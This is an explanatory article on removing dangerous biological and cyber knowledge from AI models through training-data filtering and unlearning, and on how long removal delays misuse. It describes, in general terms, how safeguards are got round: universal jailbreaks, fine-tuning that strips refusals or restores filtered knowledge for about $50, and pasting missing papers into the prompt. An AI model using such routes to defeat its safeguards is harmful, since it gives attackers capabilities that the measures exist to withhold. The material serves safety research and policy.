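# Removing hazardous knowledge from frontier AI, and how long a dangerous capability can be delayed

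## What it means to remove or delay a dangerous capability

Developers train AI models on very large collections of text, and some of what the models learn could help a person break into a computer network or build a biological weapon. Labour MP Sarah Edwards said she was not clear "why we need to train them on everything in the world" at an October 2026 hearing with the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models. For the public sector, she had in mind models built for specific tasks, which she thought would be much easier to contain. The exchange most likely took place on 13 October, since the notice for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) hearing that day lists the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, as a witness, and Edwards sits on the committee.

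One reason is that developers sell models with many uses. The same committee's later report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), notes that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, differs from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes. A firm that wants one model to help chemists, programmers and schoolteachers has to teach it chemistry and programming. A narrow model would suit a council that wants its letters sorted, but an attacker would still choose from the general models that other organisations publish.

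The harder part is that much of the material is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful purposes. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can learn from the same virology paper. Edwards's question therefore leads to two others. Does removal actually eliminate the dangerous ability while preserving the useful ones? And if everyone will eventually have access to the ability, how many months does removal or restricted access delay that?

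### How a model learns, and who holds it

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together determine which words it produces. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program feeds the model text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the program adjusts the weights to make the actual next fragment slightly more probable. After trillions of fragments, the weights encode grammar, arithmetic, programming and a fair amount of virology, all mixed together. No part of the model holds only virology, so nobody can remove that knowledge just by deleting one part.

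Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some of them. It costs a small fraction of what pretraining does, and anyone who has the weights can do it for any purpose.

It therefore matters who holds a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Users of a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers and get back replies, but never receive the weights. The developer can watch for suspicious requests, close an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run the model and alter it. The advantages of open weights include letting outside researchers study the model and preventing a few large companies from controlling all access to the technology.

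An open-weight model cannot be recalled after release. Downloaded copies run without any connection to the developer, so taking down the original page or changing the licence does not affect them. If testers find a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer cannot make people install an update. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, a news release on a filtering experiment, gives this as a reason why many governments worry about such models. Witnesses made the same point to the parliamentary committee, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee listed weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in British policy. Britain has limited means of closing that gap alone, because most leading models,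 including open-weight ones, come from firms in the United States and China.

Hosting a model gives its developer more control, though not always full control. At the October hearing, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said that his company could halt the training or deployment of a dangerous model if it controlled that model, but that it does not always have control when someone else provides the model to users. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* that Anthropic's representative, Lord Booth-Smith, attached a similar condition to his own promise to withdraw such a model. When other companies run these models on their own infrastructure, the developer depends on their cooperation. An identifiable operator can still switch the model off in that case, which is no longer possible once thousands of people hold the weights.

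### Refusal, ignorance and restricted access

When a company describes a model as safe in biology or hacking, it may mean that the model refuses to help, that the model lacks the ability, or that few people can use it. These protections can look alike to an ordinary user, who doesn't get dangerous help in any of the three cases, but they fail in very different ways.

Developers train a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which leaves the knowledge in the weights. Some models refuse less reliably than others. OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in part because, as Duff Gordon put it in LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*, it "didn't refuse enough". Refusal also depends on how much effort an attacker makes. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had found some way around the safeguards of every system they had tried.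 However, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets around all of a model's rules, had grown from minutes to several hours over successive generations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Needing several hours of an expert's time will deter a casual user. It may be enough protection for a hosted model, because the developer can notice the attempts and fix the weakness. Nobody monitors an open-weight model, and anyone who has the weights can simply train it to stop refusing.

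A language model lacks a piece of knowledge if it cannot produce the right answer however a user phrases the request. Developers can aim for this by filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it, or by unlearning, which alters a trained model to try to remove what it has learned. The University of Oxford release distinguishes denying a model the knowledge entirely from suppressing it afterwards, which others can often easily reverse.

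A model that fails to answer questions about a dangerous subject may still have the knowledge. Researchers can check by training the model further on that subject and measuring how much training it takes for the ability to return, which is known as tamper resistance. If the ability returns almost at once, the model never really lost it. If relearning takes about as much training as it would for a model that had never been trained on the subject, the knowledge was really removed. This is also the right test for claims like that of Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that says it has curbed the hacking ability of its new Kimi K3.1 Pro model.

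Even if a model never learned the hazardous material, a user who has the missing documents can give them to the model and ask for help applying them. A sufficiently capable model might also work out some of the filtered knowledge from general chemistry or biology, using the same reasoning that makes it useful elsewhere. How much either of these matters depends on how capable the model is, so results from small models may not apply to large ones.

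Restricting access limits who can use a dangerous capability but doesn't remove it from the model. A developer may offer a full-strength version only to vetted users, such as security teams at large software companies, while the public gets a version that refuses the same work. This fails if someone steals the weights or a vetted user misuses the model. It also stops helping once another organisation publishes an equally capable model, however well the first developer protects its own. For open-weight models, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which developers share a model more widely as they demonstrate its safety and hold it back where there is a credible threat of misuse.

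### Facts and skills

How much a developer can remove also depends on the kind of dangerous ability. In biology, the usual worry is that a model will help a beginner make a known pathogen. Much of what the beginner lacks is information, and most of it is in a recognisable technical literature that a filter can pick out by subject. Evaluators also often measure the ability as knowledge, by asking a model questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. Computer Weekly, citing the Institute's findings, reported that by December 2025 some systems were outscoring researchers with doctorates on scientific knowledge tests. Removing the facts from a model should lower its score towards chance.

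A score of that kind does not show that someone could build a weapon with the model's help. Laboratory work also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model that can reproduce textbook knowledge may be of little use to someone whose experiment has failed for no apparent reason. The Institute did add that AI was bringing higher-level laboratory expertise within reach of laypeople, which is closer to the real concern and harder to measure with a multiple-choice test.

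Hacking is mostly a skill. Suppose a hospital runs software with a flaw that would let an outsider read its records. To find the flaw, a model has to read the program, guess where it might go wrong, test the guess and revise it. A programmer does the same when fixing ordinary bugs. A developer can leave the specialist literature on attacks out of the training data, but much of the ability to hack comes from being good at software in general. The Institute therefore measures this ability by the tasks a model completes, and grades the tasks by the human experience they require, from apprentice level to as much as ten years in the field.

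Models have improved quickly since the Institute published those findings. According to LBC, Booth-Smith told the MPs that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had been finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month. This is the company's account of its own product, and an attacker must still exploit a vulnerability to break in. Defenders can use the discovery to repair the software first, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that this protects a service only if its operators can identify the affected systems and install the repair.

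The division is not clean, since biological misuse can take skill, such as troubleshooting an experiment, and hacking can draw on facts, such as a list of known flaws in old software. But it does suggest that filtering should work better against biological misuse than against hacking, which is already happening. Booth-Smith placed the immediate risk in the cyber domain, while allowing that models might also help people make biological or chemical weapons. According to Lynch and Corbett, in *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The number of reports does not show which models the attackers used, so it cannot be used to measure how much open-weight models have contributed.

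### A fixed capability and the moving frontier

The risk of misuse usually depends on whether a model has a fixed capability, meaning a set level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through a particular attack. The arrival of a better model does not make that attack less harmful. News about AI, by contrast, tends to follow the frontier, which is whatever the best current model can do.

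The policy researcher Helen Toner observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it. A government can follow the frontier by watching a small number of enormous computing centres. To keep a fixed capability out of circulation, it has to watch more and more people, because what once took a world-class computing cluster may, by her estimate, run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land.

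The lag for a given capability is the time between the first model that has it and the first widely available model that has it. The second date depends on which developer first publishes a model with the capability. If five companies are ready to release open-weight models of similar strength, and four of them successfully remove the ability to attack industrial control systems, the fifth company's release sets the date, and the other four companies' work does not lengthen the lag. Their work may still reduce the number of convenient sources, which helps somewhat against unskilled attackers. But removal delays a capability for the world only to the extent that every developer able to publish it either removes it or waits.

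A model's abilities may also change after its release. Toner warns that someone may develop techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much more capable hackers, which would make the capability widely available without a new release.

### Why a delay can be worth having

Some writers conclude that the only answer is nonproliferation, a policy of keeping the capability out of most hands, if possible indefinitely. Toner considers a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang the clearest statement of this view. They propose tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in technical safeguards. She accepts most of the reasoning behind it, agreeing that enough people would attempt a massively harmful attack, that society cannot at present reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. She disagrees with the conclusion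 because controlling a fixed level of capability would require steadily more intrusive measures that achieve less and less. Many supporters of open models make the same objection without proposing an alternative, which, as Toner says, does nothing to prevent the attacks.

She thinks a limited delay, which she calls an adaptation buffer, is valuable if people use it. During the delay, people with access to the strongest models can see what attackers will soon be able to do and act on it before the attackers gain that ability.

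Delaying a dangerous capability can shorten the period in which attackers have it and defenders are not ready. If defenders start work when the first capable model appears and need D months to prepare, and the capability becomes widely available after L months, that period lasts D minus L months, or zero if L is larger. To take invented figures, if preparation takes eighteen months, a six-month lag leaves society exposed for twelve months and a twelve-month lag leaves it exposed for six, even though the capability eventually spreads just as far. If defenders wait until the capability is widely available before they start, the extra six months postpone the danger without shortening it.

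The calculation also shows that a delay will not be enough if defenders need many years, as they may where hospitals or water companies have to replace old equipment. A few additional months would then remove only a small part of the exposure. Toner concedes this limit and is not optimistic about our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together within a few years, but she still prefers preparation to an attempt at permanent control.

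## Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

Developers have to filter the training data before pretraining. If the filter misses something, they can pretrain again, which is very expensive for a large model, or fall back on unlearning.

### How a filter works

A modern pretraining collection holds hundreds of millions of documents, which is far too many for people to read and would be expensive to check with a large language model. Developers therefore usually start with a list of technical terms that rarely appear outside the unwanted subject. A simple program searches for these terms and keeps, without further checks, any document that contains none or only one of them. This takes very little computing power, and most of the collection passes.

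The remaining documents go to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be hazardous. A good classifier will let through a leaflet asking people to cover their coughs so they don't spread pathogens, even if it contains listed words. The developer chooses a threshold, and the program discards every document that scores above it. The developer then pretrains a model from scratch on what is left.

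Filtering is difficult because hazardous documents are rare, so even an accurate classifier can discard far more harmless documents than hazardous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a collection of 1,000,000 documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones. A classifier that catches 95% of the hazardous documents removes 950 and leaves 50. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless documents, it discards 19,980 of them. This classifier is right about 98% of the time, but it removes more than 20 harmless documents for every hazardous one.

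The developer can lower the threshold to catch more. If the classifier then caught 99% of the hazardous documents but wrongly flagged 8% of the rest, only 10 hazardous documents would remain, but the filter would also remove 79,920 harmless ones. Many of those would be ordinary biology papers, since these look most like the hazardous ones. Whether the stricter setting is better depends on how much a model can learn from 50 hazardous documents and how much it loses when about 80,000 harmless ones are removed. Answering either question requires training models and testing them.

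### The Deep Ignorance experiment

Few organisations outside the large companies can afford to do that. The most detailed public attempt is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the University of Oxford news release. Researchers from Oxford, the AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit group that builds and studies open models, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They varied only the filtering, so that any difference in what the models knew would come from the missing text.

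The word list came from 24,453 scientific papers on subjects close to biological weapons. A language model extracted the key terms, about 6,000 according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, an article that accompanies the paper. Roughly 92% of the pretraining documents passed the word list. The classifier was trained on 198,184 labelled texts, and running it used about 0.83% of the computing power used to train the model. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. Filtering therefore adds little computation for anyone already planning to pretrain a model.

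The team compared two filter settings. The strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word list caught, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but used the classifier in the final phase, when the text was more specialised and of higher quality. The team trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

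The researchers used the biology part of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, to test what the models had failed to learn. This part has about 1,200 public questions with four choices each, so guessing scores 25%. Specialists wrote the questions about knowledge that is related to the dangerous material but fairly harmless in itself, so anyone can publish them. The test relies on the assumption that a model that doesn't know the related material won't know the dangerous material either.

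A high score doesn't necessarily reflect much knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and they had stopped training their unfiltered model once it passed 50%. To address this, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a version of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't pick one just because it looks different from the others.

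Even with these repairs, WMDP tests factual knowledge but not the practical skill that laboratory work also requires. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, but nobody has shown how much a given drop in score reduces the danger.

On the version without visible options, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored clearly below the unfiltered model, but not as low as models treated with circuit breaking. That method is applied after pretraining and disrupts a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. General ability hardly changed. The paper's abstract reports no degradation on unrelated tasks, though EleutherAI mentions that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects. The group was surprised that discarding so much text did so little harm,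 and it now thinks developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. That may be right for these models, but they were weak for their size, and the researchers warn that losing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

### How long the ignorance lasts

To measure tamper resistance, the team trained the filtered models on the missing subject, as an attacker would. They used the 24,453 papers they had drawn the word list from. The test is demanding because WMDP's writers drew their questions from the same kind of papers. The training ran for about 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and covered some 300 million tokens.

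The filtered models improved but still finished noticeably below the unfiltered one, according to EleutherAI. The models treated with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after only a little training. Earlier safeguards of that kind had generally failed within several hundred training steps, and often within a few dozen, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the hazardous subject. Filtering therefore survives the harmless modifications that users of open-weight models make all the time.

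A tenfold increase in the number of training steps can still be a small obstacle. The researchers concede in both the original and 2026 versions of *Deep Ignorance* that someone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run several thousand. In a later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such run at about $50, which is trivial whether or not the run restores all the lost performance. They describe that performance as recovered by the end of the run, while EleutherAI reports a remaining gap.

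Collecting the right documents may be a larger obstacle. Creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to assemble a comparable collection. Dangerous material should be harder to gather than a harmless substitute. But they also say that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a collection relates to what a model learns from it, so this obstacle is plausible but has not been measured.

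The filter gave almost no protection against the simpler approach of putting the relevant information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of scientific papers and asked each question twice, once alone and once with the summary in the prompt. Without the summary, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With it, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. The filter had removed facts about biology but not the ability to use facts supplied in the prompt, which is part of what makes a language model useful. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the summaries, until the researchers also fine-tuned them. No combination of defences that they tried withstood the two together.

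The team tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than one with none. They used a language model to rewrite the 24,453 papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This brought no convincing benefit. In many cases the filtered models' scores went up, perhaps because even false biology taught them how answers in biology tend to sound.

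Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues separately found that models trained without toxic and otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because filtering suits knowledge better than behaviour. A particular laboratory fact appears in few documents and a model can't state it without having learned it, whereas rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a bad request, needs no precise information. If they are right, developers can use filtering to remove knowledge of virology, but not to make a model behave well.

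### O'Brien's second thoughts

By the autumn of 2026 O'Brien had come to worry that the paper was too optimistic, though he did not withdraw any of its results. It had concentrated on what filtering could do, when he thought it should have stressed that filtering alone is not enough for a model whose weights anyone can download. The paper had already shown that attackers can fine-tune such a model on the missing subject or put the missing documents in the prompt.

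He singled out an argument, made in a footnote to the 2025 version, that a model with a search tool would add little to an attacker's abilities because the attacker could use the search tool without the model. This was plausible in 2025, when most people used these systems as chatbots. O'Brien now thinks he focused too much on the models of the day and not enough on where they were heading. He pointed out that he knows how to program and still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an attacker who already has the right papers could gain a great deal from a model that can read all of them, plan the work and correct mistakes.

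This is a strong argument, and it gets stronger as models improve. Filtering protects best when the user also lacks the hazardous knowledge. Once a model can work through a stack of papers like a capable research assistant, the protection depends on how hard the papers are to find, and many are available in libraries. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a while, then fail as models become more capable. He wants developers of open-weight models to invest in techniques that would stop a model from learning hazardous material and from reasoning about it when a user supplies it. He thinks the obstacle is a lack of scientific understanding, which more spending on existing methods won't overcome. He also fears that companies will advertise filtering as a complete solution when it is the simplest measure they could have taken.

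His criticism is weaker for hosted models, because their developers can check the documents users submit. The 2025 paper suggests that a developer could even use this weakness by giving a filtered model access to a library of sensitive papers only when it is working for a trusted user.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then pretrained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to chance, and the models kept their useful abilities.

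An unofficial summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* gives the scores as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If guessing scores 25%, the model's margin over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is a reduction of one-third "relative to chance". The score itself fell by only about three points and was already low before filtering. The result shows that a filter can lower a score without harming the rest of the model, but two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained. The *Deep Ignorance* filters brought their models much closer to chance.

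OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, by reusing the filters it had built for GPT-4o, focusing on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. O'Brien later described OpenAI's results as negative and found them hard to reconcile with his own and Anthropic's. An outside commentator who reviewed the scores saw no substantial drop on any biology task, even in virology, where a filter should have had the clearest effect. The commentator guessed that the filter had very little effect, but gave about a 40% chance that its effect was large.

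The margin is this wide because OpenAI did not publish an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text, so nobody knows what gpt-oss would have scored without filtering. Comparing it with OpenAI's hosted models doesn't settle the question, because their training data may have gone through the same filters. If it did, we would expect similar scores whether or not the filters work.

OpenAI also tested gpt-oss in a way that would tend to hide a filter's effect. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before release by training it, with access to a web browser, on tasks related to creating biological threats. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but a model with a browser can look up what the filter removed, much as the *Deep Ignorance* models could draw on a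 paper's summary when given one.

Real differences between the projects could also explain part of the gap. *Deep Ignorance* deliberately filtered too much and targeted one narrow subject, the same one it tested. Anthropic tried to remove information about four kinds of weapon. OpenAI trained on trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science and programming, and an equally accurate filter leaves more hazardous text behind in a larger collection. At the rates in the invented example, a collection of 400 million documents would still contain 20,000 hazardous ones after filtering. A stronger model may also learn more from each hazardous document and infer some of the missing information from the chemistry and biology it was meant to learn. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing filtered and unfiltered versions of a much larger model, and the companies that could afford to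 train both have not published such a comparison. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that no developer had said exactly what it filtered, how much it removed or what difference this made.

### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. An article about growing vegetables in water may devote one sentence to foodborne disease, and the filter has to either discard the whole article or keep that sentence. Language models can learn from such short passages. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English web pages that occasionally contained a French phrase, and found that it had picked up some basic French.

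Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered out only the unwanted tokens (words or parts of words) and kept the rest of each document. They tried two methods. With masking, the model reads the unwanted tokens as context, but the training program ignores its predictions of them, so it gets no direct practice in producing them. With removal, a blank marker replaces the tokens and the model never sees them. Removal makes some sentences incoherent but keeps more of the subject out.

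Whether a word should be removed depends on the words around it, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. Rathi and Radford first used an existing language model to label a sample of text, by checking which of the model's internal features became active on each token and whether those features related to medicine. They then trained a much smaller classifier, which reads text in both directions, on the sample and ran it over the whole collection.

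The researchers chose to remove medicine and keep the neighbouring subject of biology, because their models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They answered ordinary health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Their biology scores were slightly lower than the unfiltered model's, and their scores in other subjects were about the same.

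Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model trained with removal. They measured how well the filtered model predicts medical text, then calculated that an unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth as much training to predict it equally well. Dropping whole documents gave a slowdown of only about 30-fold.

The slowdown grew with the size of the model, which may seem odd, since a larger model should be better at learning from scraps. It does learn more from them. But an unfiltered model of the same size also learns more from the full medical literature, and it improves faster. Let C be the computing power spent on training, and suppose that prediction error on medical text falls as a × C^(−α) for unfiltered models and as b × C^(−β) for filtered ones, where β is smaller than α because the filtered models improve more slowly. Setting the two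 errors equal and solving for the ratio of computing power gives

slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

The last exponent is positive, so the slowdown rises with C. In a hypothetical case where β were half of α, a hundredfold increase in C would make the slowdown ten times larger. The filtered models still get better at medicine as they grow, but they fall further behind where they would have been without filtering.

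An attacker starts from a finished model that already knows English, chemistry and biology, and only has to add what is missing, so the factor of 7,000 does not measure how much filtering adds to the attacker's work. Rathi and Radford also tested this, by fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until the models predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. The model trained with removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with a leading unlearning method, the masked model needed three times as many, and the model trained without the medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. *Deep Ignorance*, which also dropped whole documents, found a much larger, tenfold advantage, although the two teams used different subjects, tests and rival methods. Dropping documents may offer less protection than the earlier paper suggests when the subject is as broad as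 medicine.

When Rathi and Radford later taught their models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and did not become noticeably more reluctant elsewhere. This was unexpected, because a model might seem to need to understand a subject to recognise questions about it. The model trained without medical documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that models can easily distinguish words they were trained to predict from words they weren't, which is enough for refusing a whole subject but not for telling one part of it from another.

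The method depends on good labels. When the researchers deliberately corrupted a fraction of them, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, but this lowered the model's performance in all areas. They also warn that the trend with size may reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from documents retrieved by a search tool. Their largest model was smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance* and far smaller than a frontier model, so the trend is encouraging but may not hold for the systems that people worry about most.

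### Models of proteins and genomes

Like chatbots, models trained on protein or genome sequences might help someone make a pathogen. Biologists use these models, which learn to fill in missing parts of a sequence much as a language model learns to predict words. They can estimate how a mutation will affect a protein, which helps in designing medicines but could also help someone make a virus more harmful. Most are open-weight and small enough for many laboratories to run and modify.

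Filtering has been the usual safeguard here. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins and found that the model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly worse for other proteins. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes. There was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so nobody could tell how much of the lost ability this had restored.

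Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the AI Security Institute, filled this gap in October 2026. They trained their own versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, on data with and without viral proteins, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

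As intended, the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at filling in viral sequences but performed about the same on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, as in Rathi and Radford's experiment. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions about mutations in viral proteins, but filtered models gained only 36% as much as unfiltered ones. For other proteins, they gained 99% as much. The effect also varied between virus families. Retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models did best, accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's loss in ability to fill in viral sequences. Several other families showed almost no loss on mutation predictions, often because the unfiltered model had little skill there to lose. An average over all viruses could therefore give a developer false confidence about a particular virus.

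Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 in rented computing time and slightly worsened performance on other proteins. Even fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, restored some of the ability to predict viral mutations. This is less reassuring than the *Deep Ignorance* result, where harmless text restored nothing.

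The cost of recovery rose with model size, from next to nothing for the smallest models. Larger models learned faster during fine-tuning but had a bigger gap to close, and they needed more fine-tuning even as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford had found that this share shrinks as models grow. The results may differ because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models. However, they trained only one model of each kind, and the cost would have to rise far above $79 to deter anyone with serious intentions.

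The price of recovery does not include the work of finding the sequences. This is a fair simplification for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. A filter might hold up better where the data is harder to find, because the models could not work out one family of viruses from what they had learned about others. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may have to be combined with limits on who can get the model, or the sequences needed to retrain it. Such limits would also burden the many researchers who use those databases to develop vaccines and medicines.

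### The same tools in a censor's hands

A government could use the same filtering that keeps virology out of a model to keep citizens from learning about a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, and filtering is one of their examples. They cite reports that Chinese AI companies filter out politically "problematic" material and compile lists of forbidden keywords, much as a safety team might list pathogens. Filtering censors especially thoroughly because users cannot persuade a model to describe an event it has never read about. Censorship in one country can also affect models built elsewhere. Western models have given less information in Simplified Chinese than in other languages, apparently because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available in it.

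The best reply is that censors already knew about keyword lists without help from safety researchers, and that very few organisations can use the more advanced methods. Ball and Hackemann themselves say that filtering a model's training data requires enormous resources and access to the whole training process. A government that controls a company with both can already order it to leave material out. Ball and Hackemann also don't want safety research to stop. They ask for better auditing and for competition among models, so that no single developer decides what everyone can find out.

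The weaknesses of filtering also limit its use to a censor. A reader who has a banned article can paste it into the prompt, and anyone with a collection of banned articles can train an open-weight model on them. Neither workaround helps in a country where people can't get the articles, and better techniques could remove these limits. The token-level methods make it easier to cut a single topic out of otherwise ordinary text. The safeguard O'Brien hopes for would also be very useful to a censor, because it would stop a model from reasoning about a subject even when the documents are in the prompt.

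A safety team, by contrast, can say what it has removed. A developer could publish the subjects it filters and let outsiders check that the list covers weapons and not politics, while keeping the filtered documents private. O'Brien and colleagues came close to this when they released their models and code but withheld the text they had filtered out.

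## Removing or suppressing knowledge inside the model

If a developer finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model, it is too late to filter the training data. The alternative is unlearning, which means training the model a little further to try to remove that knowledge and nothing else.

### Training a model to forget

The developer needs a collection of text on the subject the model should forget, and another that represents what it should keep. Unlearning has to raise the model's prediction error on the material to forget while holding it steady on the material to keep. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a common version of this objective:

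loss = −(error on the material to forget) + α × (error on the material to keep)

Training adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible. Because of the minus sign, making the model worse at the unwanted subject lowers the total. The developer chooses α, which sets how heavily damage to everything else counts. If α is zero, nothing protects the rest of the model, and the method is ordinary training in reverse, called gradient ascent. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that gradient ascent tends to disrupt unrelated knowledge as well.

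*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a gentler method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which later studies often use for comparison. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces random-looking numbers partway through, while harmless text produces nearly the same numbers as before. The later layers then receive no usable information about the hazardous text.

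### Why the knowledge comes back

These methods change what the model does with hazardous text, but a model can stop giving an answer while the information stays in the weights. Suppose some early layers retrieve the year the World Health Organization was founded and some later layers put it into words. Training can raise the model's error on this question just by disrupting the later layers. The early layers still retrieve the year, so any further training that repairs the later layers will restore the answer.

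Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the fact is zero. Suppose a model learned that an organisation was founded in 1948. If the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead, training would have produced slightly different weights. If unlearning had removed the fact, nobody could tell from the remaining weights which of the two years the model had originally learned.

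Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157 questions. After unlearning all five groups, they retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Since the four groups don't reveal the answers to the fifth, any answers the model recovered must still have been in its weights after unlearning. To check this, they did the same kind of retraining with invented birthdays on a model that had never seen them. It scored at most 31.2%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

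The researchers tested gradient ascent with protection for other knowledge, RMU, and training on false answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining, so most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed. The 88% figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because some correct answers are guesses. If the original model scored 70%, for example, 88% of that would be about 62%, or roughly four-fifths of the original's margin over chance.

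Deeb and Roger could still recover the supposedly forgotten dates even after applying RMU so forcefully that accuracy on the material to keep fell to 25%. The methods worked much better on the invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three kept recovery below 35%, not far above guessing. A developer who tests unlearning on facts added by fine-tuning may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

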